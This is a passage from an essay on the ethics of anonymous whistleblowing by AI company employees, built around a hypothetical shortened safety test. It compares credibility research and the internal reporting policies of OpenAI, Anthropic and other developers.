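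An employee can therefore be faithful to the law while breaking a company rule. In version A of the shortened-test case, the company has published a false safety report. If the researcher tells a regulator, she helps the authorities find out whether the company has broken the law. She could do this anonymously and still respect the legal system more than a colleague who kept quiet out of loyalty. In version B there is no offence to report, but she could tell a legislator that the law sets no minimum length for such tests. An appeal to change the law is close to what Rawls had in mind, and she can make it without breaking any law.

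*From Labor Sitdowns to Civil Rights Sitins* traces Rawls's concentration on government partly to the legal strategy of the civil rights movement. Car workers had occupied their factories in sit-down strikes in the 1930s, and the Supreme Court ruled against the tactic in 1939. So when Black students began to sit in at segregated lunch counters in 1960, the movement's lawyers had good reason to distinguish the sit-ins from the strikes. Rawls's theory reflected that distinction and so gave little attention to economic justice. King was less careful about the distinction, and in 1961 he told a convention of car workers in Detroit that the sit-ins descended directly from their strikes.

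Other theorists have since extended the definition of civil disobedience to include private targets. Dissent's *More on Civil Disobedience* discusses Michael Walzer's attempt to widen the traditional definition to cover the sit-down strike of 1936–37, and later writers have defended civil disobedience that targets banks, health insurers and laboratories. A safety disclosure can therefore be a protest against a company. But a company's rules are still not laws, and an employee who breaks one owes the public less of an apology than someone who breaks a law.

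### Non-violence, respect and accepting punishment

Civility usually includes non-violence, a condition that can apply even to someone who only sends an email. Rawls was concerned with physical injury and interference with other people's liberties. Later theorists add psychological harm, so they hold that a protester should not set out to humiliate her opponents. For example, the researcher can report the length of the test without publishing a colleague's private messages.

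But non-violence is a poor measure of how much harm a disclosure does. Raz pointed out that a lawful strike by ambulance workers may hurt more people than a minor act of vandalism. Similarly, an employee who leaked instructions for making a pathogen would commit no violence but could do far more damage than a protester who breaks a window. Delmas's requirement that leakers take precautions against harm is much more useful here.

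Some theorists also expect protesters to behave respectfully, or with decorum. Critics reply that people in power often call protesters uncivil to silence them, and that anger can be a reasonable response to injustice. For a discloser, the demand seems modest and mostly sensible. David Robinson criticised OpenAI's culture without insulting his former colleagues. A letter can be fair or vicious whether or not it is signed.

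Accepting punishment is the condition that anonymous disclosers most plainly fail. Theorists have proposed at least four versions of it: the protester must submit to arrest and prosecution, plead guilty, refrain from defending her act, or refrain from complaining about the sentence. Delmas thinks that only submission to arrest and prosecution follows from the demand not to evade the law. Dworkin thinks accepting punishment can be a good strategy but is not a duty. Greenawalt adds that punishment may prevent dissenters from helping anyone in future. Scheuerman thinks nobody can reasonably expect them to accept very long sentences or heavy fines.

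Each of these arguments is stronger when the penalty is private retaliation. A court hears both sides, applies a public law, and usually imposes a sentence that ends. A company that fires its accuser judges its own case and may give another reason for the dismissal, and blacklisting has no fixed end. Daniel Kokotajlo risked far more by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement than a protester would normally pay in fines for blocking a road.

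*Whistleblowing and Nonviolence* compares whistleblowers, who become vulnerable as soon as they reveal themselves, with activists who do not try to avoid arrest. The comparison describes their courage fairly, but it is a weak argument that whistleblowers have a duty to reveal themselves, because an activist who accepts arrest submits to a legal system she may respect, while a whistleblower who accepts dismissal submits to the organisation she has accused.

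Accepting retaliation may even undermine the law. If a statute forbids employers to punish a disclosure, an employee who accepts dismissal lets the company break the statute and shows her colleagues that it won't protect them. Scheuerman's warning about complicity in unfair trials applies here. An employee who wants to show fidelity to law should sue, or disclose anonymously so that the company can't tell whom to punish.

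Employees still have practical reasons to face reprisals in public. *The dynamics of employee dissent* applies to organisations the idea of "jiu-jitsu", that a visible reprisal can rebound on whoever carries it out. Something similar happened when OpenAI retreated over its exit agreements. But the tactic depends on the public seeing the reprisal and caring about it, and a junior researcher whose contract quietly lapses may get no attention. She can choose to take that risk, and people may admire her for it, but nobody is entitled to demand it of her.

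### What can replace a name?

Rawls was right that willingness to make a sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity, but an unsigned disclosure isn't necessarily good evidence of insincerity. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all accusers are sincere, and that 30% of the sincere ones and 5% of the insincere ones sign their names. A signature should then raise readers' estimate that the accuser is sincere from 50% to 86%, while the lack of one should lower it only to 42%.

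If harsher retaliation reduces the shares of sincere and insincere accusers who sign to 6% and 1%, a signed accuser is still 86% likely to be sincere. An unsigned accuser is now 49% likely to be sincere, almost the same as if readers knew nothing about signatures. The more dangerous it is to sign, the less anyone can infer from a missing name. A company that punishes disclosers therefore has a poor argument when it says that an honest critic would have come forward.

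Delmas suggests that a leaker can prove her commitment without accepting punishment, and gives the example of Snowden, who condemned himself to a life in exile or prison. But the public knows about that sacrifice only because he gave his name. An anonymous discloser may also have taken a serious risk, but she cannot prove it to strangers without helping them identify her.

Instead, she can often provide evidence that makes her sincerity less important, as the Meta employee did by handing over the chatbot rules themselves. The researcher could tell a regulator which logs record the start and end of the biological test. If the logs show that the test lasted five days, her motives hardly matter. They would matter more if she had chosen the logs selectively, so she should also mention anything that supports the company, such as extra staff or unusually clear early results.

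Giving a name does more than prove sincerity. The National Communication Association quotes researchers who say that named whistleblowers are available for follow-up questions and may find it easier to win support from people who matter. An anonymous employee can still answer many questions through a secure inbox or a journalist who knows her identity. But it is harder for her to win support, because she can't testify at a public hearing or stand beside a senator who is proposing a bill.

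Taking responsibility is the one purpose that eventually requires a name, but the name can come later. The researcher could report the test now and identify herself once she has left the company and her shares are safe. This would satisfy Greenawalt, Brownlee and Scheuerman, and it would clear the eight colleagues who had been under suspicion in the meantime. Because a private intention to come forward is easy to abandon, she could leave a signed statement with a lawyer, with instructions to publish it on a certain date.

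Some claims, like Evan Hubinger's about Anthropic's missing alignment plan, depend so heavily on who makes them that they would lose most of their force by waiting. If the researcher's complaint were that her managers no longer cared about safety, no log could settle it, and people would reasonably want to know who she was and what she had seen. But her complaint is about the length of the test, which a regulator with access to the company's records could check without learning her name.

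## Is it fair to accuse anonymously, and may a discloser deceive?

An employee who has no duty to protest openly may still owe something to the people she accuses. They could lose their jobs or reputations because of a report from someone they cannot question. Leaving her name off the report also may not be enough to keep her anonymous. If a manager asks her directly whether she was the source, she has to decide whether to lie.

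### The case against an unnamed accuser

The philosopher Sissela Bok (1980), in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, compares whistleblowing to sounding an alarm. As Delmas notes, Bok thinks it includes an accusation and so must be fair to the accused. She considers open accusations fairer, partly because everyone can examine the accuser's motives. She does not rule out anonymous accusations, but says anonymous accusers have a strong obligation to inform the accused of the charge and to supply evidence that others can check.

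In *Anonymity and whistleblowing* (1982), Elliston weighed the arguments against anonymous whistleblowing and defended it, mainly because it helps to put wrongdoing right. One of those arguments is that people accused of wrongdoing should be able to confront their accuser, since otherwise they cannot fully defend themselves. In *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system* (2015), Young identifies this argument as the source of the long-standing belief that investigators trust anonymous reports less.

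The argument's strength depends on whether the disclosure accuses a person or describes a practice. If the researcher in the shortened-test case writes that her manager faked the safety report, he needs to know when he allegedly did it, and he may want to show that the writer has a grudge. If she writes that a six-week test took five days, the company can answer from its records without knowing who she is. A claim that a model gives dangerous answers is even easier to check, because the company can ask the model the same questions.

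A report about a safety problem can also accuse a person. In a team of nine, a report that a test was cut short implicates whoever ran the team. The researcher who reports it can leave out the team leader's name, but the recipient should still hear the leader's side before anyone punishes him. Courts let defendants confront witnesses because testimony may convict them, while police may act on an anonymous tip because it only tells them where to look. A regulator who checks the company's logs is using the report as a tip. A newspaper holds no hearing, so its reporter should ask the company for a reply before publishing.

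In *Anonymous Arguments*, Aberdein makes a similar distinction between arguments, which people can judge without knowing who made them, and claims that rest on the speaker's authority. In 1936 Albert Einstein refused to address an anonymous reviewer's criticisms of a paper he had submitted to the *Physical Review*, and took it to another journal. The reviewer was right, and Einstein's conclusion had changed substantially by the time the paper appeared.

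In September 2018, the New York Times published an anonymous editorial by an official who claimed to belong to a "resistance" inside the Trump administration. Its claims depended much more on the author's word. Richardson and Scott (2022) found that people who responded to it were torn between its message and its author's identity. Their interest in the author was reasonable, since an official's account of what colleagues privately think is worth little unless the official is in a position to know.

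Anonymity also makes it safer to disclose something out of malice. Delmas describes how senior officials in the Bush administration told the press that Valerie Plame worked for the CIA. They wanted to discredit her husband, who had found no evidence that Saddam Hussein had bought uranium in Niger, and they put her life in danger. Requiring evidence protects people against false accusations, but it would not have stopped this leak, because the information was true. The recipient must therefore also ask whether the public needs to know. A spiteful employee can do less damage by disclosing how long a test lasted, because a true figure serves the public and a false one is easy to refute.

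Suspicion among colleagues is harder to answer. According to Transparency International's *Confidentiality*, some guides treat open reporting as the ideal partly because it reduces the risk of mistrust at work. The National Communication Association recounts that at Norway's national lottery, which had 322 employees, the chief executive called the unidentified whistleblower the "unknown enemy", and people inside and outside the organisation tried to find him. Managers are mostly to blame for such a hunt, but a discloser can usually foresee it and should count it as a harm.

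*Whistleblower protection in the digital age* argues that technical anonymity is not enough without legal protection and a workplace that deals sensibly with mistakes. Managers in such a workplace would ask why the test was so short before asking who had talked. Recipients of a complaint can also help protect its source. For example, a regulator could request the dates of all the company's recent tests, so that the request wouldn't reveal which test the complaint was about.

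### Do recipients believe anonymous reports?

Several experiments have found that professionals find anonymous reports less credible, though the effect on their actions is less consistent. In *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats on Investigations*, Hunton and Rose (2011) asked 83 experienced members of company audit committees to assess an allegation that executives had manipulated the accounts. The researchers varied whether the allegation was anonymous and how much it threatened the committee member's own reputation.

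The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) reports that committee members found an anonymous allegation less credible than an identical one with a name attached. They often chose not to investigate the anonymous allegation, but put significant resources into investigating the named one. They also found the allegation less credible when it threatened their own reputations, which Rose interprets as a way of justifying a decision to ignore it. He concluded that an independent third party should assess such reports.

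*Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012) found that chief audit executives, who run companies' internal audits, also considered anonymous reports significantly less credible. They also found reports less credible when these alleged that someone had exploited serious weaknesses in internal controls, which would reflect badly on the executives themselves, but they spent more on investigating those reports.

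Young's experiment is the most useful for a discloser because it tested what happens after the first message. In it, 301 compliance and accounting professionals each played an outside consultant to an invented glass company. Each read one of ten versions of an exchange in which an employee told an investigator that the chief executive wanted to backdate about $2 million of sales. The employee was either anonymous or named, gave all or half of the facts at first, and then did or did not answer a request for more. Participants rated the report's credibility from 0 to 100.

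| What the employee sent | Anonymous | Named | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the facts, then no reply | 72.7 | 78.3 | 5.6 |
| All the facts, then a reply with nothing new | 78.5 | 77.5 | −1.0 |
| Half the facts, then the rest | 73.8 | 81.0 | 7.2 |
| Half the facts, then a reply with nothing new | 71.9 | 76.9 | 5.0 |
| Half the facts, then no reply | 64.7 | 80.5 | 15.8 |

Young writes that anonymous reports scored more than 32 points lower, but that figure is the sum of the gaps in all five rows. The average gap is 6.5 points. The gap is by far the largest for the anonymous employee who gave half the facts and then went silent. Going silent did not lower the score of a named employee who had given just as little.

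*The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (Young, Courtney and colleagues, 2020), the published account of the experiment, reports no statistically significant gap when the employee and the investigator could exchange messages. That does not show that the gap disappeared. The dissertation's test compared anonymous employees who supplied the missing half of the facts with named employees who sent a single message. A gap of 5.6 points remained, and with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

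The participants could also allocate up to $100,000 to an investigation. On average, they allocated almost the same amount to anonymous reports (about $60,400) as to named ones (about $60,900). Young suggests that everyone may have thought the allegation worth investigating, or that anonymous reports may have seemed more expensive to investigate.

The first explanation makes sense if a small chance of serious wrongdoing justifies an investigation. Suppose an investigation costs $60,000 and finding a real fraud saves $2 million. Investigating is then worthwhile if the report is more than 3% likely to be true, so an investigator who thinks a named report is 79% likely to be true and an anonymous one 72% likely should pursue both. For a danger that could kill thousands of people, the threshold would be far lower.

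Young's participants had nothing personal at stake, unlike the directors in Hunton and Rose's experiment. This may be why only the directors neglected anonymous reports, although the two experiments also differed in other ways. An AI company's head of testing would be in much the same position as those directors if she were asked to investigate a test she had cut short herself. The researcher should therefore expect an anonymous report to be taken more seriously by a regulator, or by a board member who had no part in the decision to cut the test short.

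These experiments used invented accounting frauds, and professionals may handle a hypothetical budget differently from a real one at work. Many companies formally accept anonymous reports. A report by the Parliament of Australia cites a survey in which 79% of private businesses said they accepted them, with rates of 92.5% among large organisations and 60.7% among small ones. A company can still accept a report without investigating it.

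Documents and two-way contact each solve part of the problem. If the company can see the documents, it can respond to them without knowing who supplied them. Two-way contact mainly lets an investigator follow up, for example by asking what a log entry means or passing on the accused manager's explanation. Where contact is impossible, Transparency International advises organisations to encourage as much detail as possible in the first report. Neither documents nor contact protects colleagues from suspicion, and a document that only a few people could open may increase it.

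### Withholding a name and denying the report

People who object to deception by whistleblowers often run together four acts that deserve different answers:

- leaving her name off a disclosure;
- denying, when someone asks, that she made it;
- taking or copying documents under false pretences;
- misstating the evidence.

Leaving a name off a report is the easiest form of concealment to defend because it tells nobody anything false. Readers can see that the name is missing and can believe the report a little less, which Aberdein treats as a reasonable exchange for anonymity.

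A denial is a lie and needs a better excuse. Bok proposed a test for such excuses in *Lying* (1978). Someone considering a lie should first look for a truthful alternative. If there is none, they should ask whether they could publicly defend the lie, as a general practice, to reasonable people, including those it would deceive.

The researcher could refuse to answer instead of lying, but refusing could identify her. Suppose the manager asks all nine people who knew about the test whether they were the source. Before he asks, each has a one in nine chance of being the source. If the other eight truthfully say no and she declines to answer, he can be almost certain that she was the source. A refusal would protect her only if several of the others also refused, and she can hardly arrange that without telling them why.

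Suppose employees who had reported a grave danger to a suitable authority were allowed to deny it to an employer who would punish them. Most lies stop working once the liar announces a policy of telling them, but these denials would still protect the source. If a manager knew that one of nine employees had made the report and that the source would deny it, the manager would learn nothing from nine denials, and each employee's chance of being the source would stay at one in nine. A manager who wanted the name in order to retaliate could not fairly complain.

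The practice does harm the other eight, because their honest denials would also become worthless. The researcher must not make this worse by hinting that one of them made the disclosure. If the company is about to dismiss a colleague for her disclosure, she has to clear that person, even if the only way is to come forward.

The Norwegian lottery case shows that such a lie can be limited to who made the report, without deceiving anyone about the reported conduct. The National Communication Association reports that Peer Jacob Svenkerud denied being the whistleblower, and that according to the scholars who studied the case he was the only one who lied when asked. The board chairman, who had the power to act, knew the truth throughout. Outside investigations by Norway's Auditor General and the consulting firm Deloitte then substantiated the allegations against the chief executive.

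Denial is much harder to defend when the employer has a legitimate reason to ask. If someone has leaked instructions for making a pathogen, the company needs to know how they got out and who has them. The researcher should not lie to a regulator or a court either, because they need the truth to decide what to do, and lying to them may be a crime. A denial could also hurt her later. The Society of Professional Journalists' *The Whistleblower Project* warns that an employee who sues over a reprisal must show that the employer knew she was the whistleblower.

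*The Responsibility to Lie and the Obligation to Report* (Sanders, 2013) summarises a broader defence, based on the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer, that the deception whistleblowing sometimes requires can testify to a larger truth. This is too permissive as a general rule, because someone convinced that AI will kill everyone could use it to excuse almost any falsehood. It is safer to ask whom the lie deceives and what they need to know. An employer who intends to retaliate has no good claim to the discloser's name, but the public has a strong claim to accurate facts about a danger.

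### Taking documents

If the researcher copies a document that her job allows her to read, she breaches confidence and may break the law, but she need not lie. Borrowing a colleague's login by pretending that she needs it to finish a chart is worse, because she deceives someone who has done nothing wrong, and the company's records may point to that colleague as the source.

Bok's question about truthful alternatives usually rules this out. The researcher can tell a regulator which logs exist and where the company keeps them, and a regulator with the power to demand records can then obtain them. Delmas accepts that even theft of government documents can be justified, and an employee could have a comparable case if managers were about to destroy the only proof that they had hidden a grave danger. The argument for copying is also stronger when the recipient is a journalist, who cannot compel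 a company to hand over records. But a journalist may publish what the researcher provides, so the researcher has to be more careful about what it contains.

### Misstating the evidence

A false statement about the evidence fails Bok's test because it deceives the people the disclosure is supposed to inform. In version A, the researcher complains that the company published a false account of a safety test. If she says the test took two days when it took five, she gives the public another false account. No reasonable public would accept a practice that lets sources invent numbers whenever they feel strongly enough, because it could not then trust any source's numbers.

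Exaggeration is also a poor tactic. Cutting testing from six weeks to five days, a reduction of 88%, is bad enough. If she claims that the company did no testing at all, it can publish one log and appear to have refuted her. The next employee to report a shortened test will then find it harder to be taken seriously.

A missing name does not have this effect, because readers can see that it is missing and allow for that, whereas they can't allow for a false number unless they know it is false. For the same reason, the researcher may be vague where she needs protection. She can write "less than a week" instead of "five days", which is still true and reveals slightly less, and she can truthfully call herself "an employee" instead of "a researcher".

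However, concealing an identity can mislead readers about the evidence. Aberdein gives the example of Nathan Smith Davis, the founding editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. After critics accused Davis in 1895 of breaching the association's code of ethics over advertising, the journal printed a number of pseudonymous defences of him, many of which turned out to be his own. Readers thought they were hearing from several independent supporters. A researcher who sent a reporter three letters as three different employees would create the same false impression, which matters because several sources are much more convincing than one. She should also not claim a more senior job than she has, or present something a colleague told her as her own observation.

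### What a discloser should leave out

Some true information is too dangerous to publish, and a careless disclosure can do harm even if nobody is attacked. Delmas praises Snowden for working with journalists who edited his material. WikiLeaks, by contrast, put unedited documents from Manning online. The release does not appear to have harmed military personnel, but prosecutors predicted that exposing diplomats' confidential contacts would discourage human rights activists from seeking American help.

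At an AI developer, the clearest case for withholding information from the public is dangerous technical detail, such as the questions in a biological weapons test, the model's answers, or the prompts that got past its safeguards. The public needs to know that a safeguard failed, but not how to make it fail. A government expert may need the details to judge how serious the failure is. In that case, the researcher should say where the details are and let the expert obtain them securely.

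No ordinary safety disclosure requires a model's weights, the numbers a company produces by training it. The weights would not show, for example, how long a test had lasted. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass copies to others, and the company cannot get those copies back.

Security weaknesses need different treatment because often only the company can repair them. Researchers who find flaws in software commonly tell the maker first and publish after a deadline, often 90 days. An employee of an AI developer could do much the same by reporting the weakness anonymously within the company, then going to a regulator if the company does nothing. She can tell outsiders that the company ignored a serious weakness for months and leave out how to exploit it.

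Personal data raises a question of fairness as well as safety. Colleagues' private messages may be embarrassing and prove nothing, and users' conversations with a chatbot belong to people who have no part in the dispute. A message in which a manager orders staff to falsify a report is different because it is itself the evidence, but the researcher can usually remove the names of junior staff who only received it.

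### Proving that the test was cut short

The researcher can prove her main claim with dates. She needs the part of the project plan that sets aside six weeks, the start and end times of the test's first and last runs, and the release date. In version A, she also needs the sentence in the published safety report saying that the company completed the test as planned. She can black out the questions, answers and scores.

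Dates alone could mislead, though. Suppose the plan assigned two people to the test for six weeks, a total of 60 working days, and the company instead assigned ten people for five days, a total of 50. The effort fell by only a sixth. She should report the staffing too, along with any reason to think that extra people could not make up for lost time. For example, one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities had emerged only two months into testing.

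If she is afraid that someone will alter the logs, she can send the regulator a hash of the log file. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file, and changing a single character in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody can reconstruct a long log from its hash, so sending the hash reveals nothing about the test's contents. When the regulator later obtains the log from the company, it can run the same program on it, and if the two strings match, the file is the one the researcher had.

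A mismatch proves less than a match, because the company may have tampered with the log or may only have exported the file in another format. Even a match cannot show that the log was accurate in the first place, so the regulator would want to compare the log with other records, such as computing bills and staff calendars.

A journalist cannot demand the log, but she can ask the company how long the test took and whether the plan had allowed six weeks. If the company confirms the dates, the researcher's identity hardly matters. If it refuses to answer, the journalist can report the refusal and look for a second source among the other eight. She can do all of this without seeing any of the test questions.

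## What do the companies' own reporting channels offer?

Several AI developers let employees report a safety concern inside the company without giving their names, but the company still decides what happens to the report. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have published their whistleblowing policies, and Anthropic has published only part of its policy. The details of such policies matter to the researcher in the shortened-test case because the people who receive her report may work for the managers who shortened the test.

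### What the 2024 letter asked for

Eleven of the thirteen people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024 were current or former OpenAI employees, as Platformer reported, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. All six who withheld their names were from OpenAI. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

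- The company will not forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
- It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
- It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public or any of those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
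- It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the last principle, the signers conceded that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should try it before going public. Until then, they wanted employees to stay free to go public straight away.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), it also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's announcement of its revised policy (2026) dates the hotline to April 2024, before the letter. The hotline met only part of the letter's second principle, because reports went to OpenAI's own staff and not to a regulator or an independent body.

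### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI published a three-page Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, five months after the row over its exit agreements. In that version, OpenAI (2024) promised to investigate alleged misconduct but referred complaints about business decisions, including product launches, to the teams responsible for them. The researcher's complaint in version B of the shortened-test case could therefore have gone back to the people who had shortened the test.

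In January, OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy that treats "AI safety concerns" as a separate category. An employee can raise any good-faith concern that a product could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. OpenAI's examples include gaps in its testing and launch processes, so the category would cover both versions of the shortened test.

OpenAI responds less strongly to a safety concern than to an allegation of misconduct. For misconduct, it assigns an investigator who gathers documents and interviews people. It aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the Compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which OpenAI says is "not considered a formal investigation". If senior managers had knowingly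 approved a five-day test, Compliance could close the matter without deciding whether five days was enough.

The researcher would therefore want Compliance to treat her report as one about misconduct. It probably would in version A, where the safety report was false. Version B might also qualify if the six weeks came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the company lists intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. But it also lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as a safety concern, so the outcome depends largely on how Compliance reads her report. She should name the rule she thinks managers broke.

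An OpenAI employee can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, and Compliance can send them questions there without learning who they are. OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would identify them. The 2024 policy also forbade staff to try to find out who had made an anonymous report. OpenAI does not repeat that ban in the 2026 policy, and instead promises to respect a request for anonymity.

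OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy does not guarantee that an employee's report will reach the board. Compliance may take a safety concern to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, "as appropriate". Serious misconduct may go to the board's Audit Committee. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes that an employee who disagrees with the outcome has no stated right of appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee.

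OpenAI tells employees that they may report to a regulator, the police or Congress without notifying the company first, and it links to the California Attorney General's hotline. However, it lists leaks to the media as misconduct, although it says in an appendix for staff in the EU that the law there sometimes protects public disclosure.

OpenAI's list of outside authorities also omits private safety organisations, and this gap mattered in the dispute over the three researchers the company fired in October 2026. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) write in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that one of the researchers, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face hack. Another, Mikita Balesni, says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The researchers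 say they never went beyond the mandates of their jobs. Koch runs AIWI, so the article comes from one side of the argument. The policy would not have settled the dispute for either side. It protects reports to government bodies, whereas the signers of the 2024 letter had also wanted a route to independent experts.

### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for testing and safeguarding its models as they become more capable. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published at the time. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, but research partners and outside evaluators also seem able to use it.

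At Anthropic, reports go through NAVEX, a commercial hotline provider, to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, held that role when the policy came out. Complaints about the officer go to the company's president instead.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three internal channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of the company's services, a forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the scaling policy. An employee of a company with this arrangement could anonymously report a shortened test if the scaling policy required six weeks of testing. If only a project plan required the six weeks, she might have to use the forum.

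The table compares the two policies. For Anthropic, it also draws on the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of AI developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners |
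| What they may report | Misconduct and any good-faith safety concern | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who receives it | Compliance, directly or through the Integrity Line; for misconduct also managers, HR, Legal or Security | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if it concerns that officer |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, with two-way messages |
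| Who investigates | Compliance, HR, legal or security staff for misconduct; Compliance and experts review safety concerns | Staff independent of the department concerned, judging by the institute's rating |
| When the board hears | When Compliance thinks it appropriate | The institute credits no separate route to the board for complaints about executives |
| Going outside | Free to tell authorities without notice; media leaks are misconduct | Explains how to report to outside bodies; no credit from the institute for protecting disclosure to the media |

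### What the other developers publish

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. Google's code of conduct lists where employees and contractors can raise concerns and forbids retaliation. Meta's code mentions a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, but that policy is not public. In late 2025, the publication Transformer asked Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, whether they would publish their policies on AI whistleblowing, and neither responded.

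Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was writing a separate procedure for reporting AI risks, which employees could use anonymously. Every report would ultimately go to an internal governance team, the director of alignment and risk, and the chief AI officer. The chief AI officer would therefore receive complaints about their own decisions, such as a decision to rush a release.

xAI has said that its employees have whistleblower protections when they tell government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". A shortened test would be hard to fit under that phrase. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI answered that it had an internal policy but did not publish it. Anthropic gave the same answer, then published its policy the following month.

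Microsoft is more open about its internal whistleblowing system than any of them. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index does not grade Microsoft, but it names the company, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as highly open about its system. Such companies publish yearly statistics on how employees use their systems.

Internal channels also matter more when employees cannot speak publicly. Wilkins reported in November that Google DeepMind staff in London were increasingly frustrated by legally binding limits on what they could say (*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026).

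### How outsiders rate the channels

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria. Its risk governance score covers risk culture, which includes whether staff can speak up. The median company scored 20% on governance as a whole. A company that copied the best practice of each of its rivals would have scored 75%.

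Most of the plans gave employees few independent people to turn to. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero. Anthropic, which scored 75%, was the only company to describe such a role in detail. The scores measure written commitments, so a company with a good plan could still treat its critics badly.

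The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index scores each company's whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each worth up to 10 points, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. A company gets 0 on any item for which there is no information. The table shows seven of the items and the overall averages.

| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous two-way contact | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
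| Separate route for complaints about executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for telling outside AI safety bodies and regulators | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for responsible disclosure to the media | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Right to appeal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks for retaliation over 12 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Measuring how well the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
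| Overall average, all 29 items | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Some of these scores look wrong. OpenAI gets 0 for anonymous two-way contact, although its policy offers it. It gets 10 for a separate route for complaints about executives, which its policy does not describe and AIWI lists as missing. The institute may have relied on OpenAI's survey answers for the second score. The two items carry equal weight, so correcting both would not change OpenAI's average.

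Google's score of 5.6 rests largely on what Google told the institute, and employees cannot hold a company to a survey answer as easily as to a published policy. The differences among the top three are too small to mean much, but the gap between them and xAI is probably real.

The institute considers Meta's policy reasonable as written but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. The institute stopped collecting evidence in early June 2026, so its ratings do not reflect OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers.

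### When the accused company runs the channel

A company that investigates itself has reasons to find nothing wrong. If its compliance team agreed that five days of testing was too short, the company might have to withdraw a model, and someone could use the finding to sue it. The compliance team also depends on the company's executives for pay and promotion.

Until 2026, OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, and Transformer noted that the same lawyers would have to respond for the company. AIWI welcomes the larger role for Compliance but says it is unclear how independent that team is from Legal, HR and the executives. It also warns that OpenAI has not ruled out claiming attorney-client privilege over discussions of a report, which could keep those discussions out of a retaliation case.

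Getting a report to the board does not remove the conflict, because the executive it accuses may still run the company and direct its staff. Milner-Smyth gives an example from Barclays in *Three essential insights for your whistleblowing management strategy*. The bank's board received an anonymous letter accusing the chief executive, Jes Staley, of improperly influencing a recruitment. Staley, still in charge, told the bank's security staff to find the writer. British regulators fined him, American regulators fined the bank, and Barclays cut his pay.

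US Securities and Exchange Commission data cited by AIWI suggest that reporting internally is risky. Among successful whistleblowers, 75% had first reported inside their companies, compared with 95% of the people in documented retaliation cases. If both percentages applied to the same 1,000 whistleblowers, and 100 of them suffered retaliation, it would have affected 95 of the 750 who reported internally first (about 13%) and five of the other 250 (2%).

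The real figures describe different groups, so this sixfold difference is only a rough guide. It probably arises partly because a company may never learn who went to a regulator, and it cannot punish a person it does not know about.

Some arrangements reduce the company's conflict of interest more than others. An outside hotline operator can hide the reporter's identity, but the company still decides how to respond. A direct line to independent directors changes who decides, although Hunton and Rose's experiment suggests that directors discount allegations that threaten their own reputations. A right of appeal helps if the person hearing the appeal had no part in the first decision.

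Companies can also bring in outsiders who do not wait for a complaint. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* proposes reviews in which an independent firm can interview staff, who may mention problems they have not told senior managers about. The board would normally get a detailed report. Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42 have committed to such reviews.

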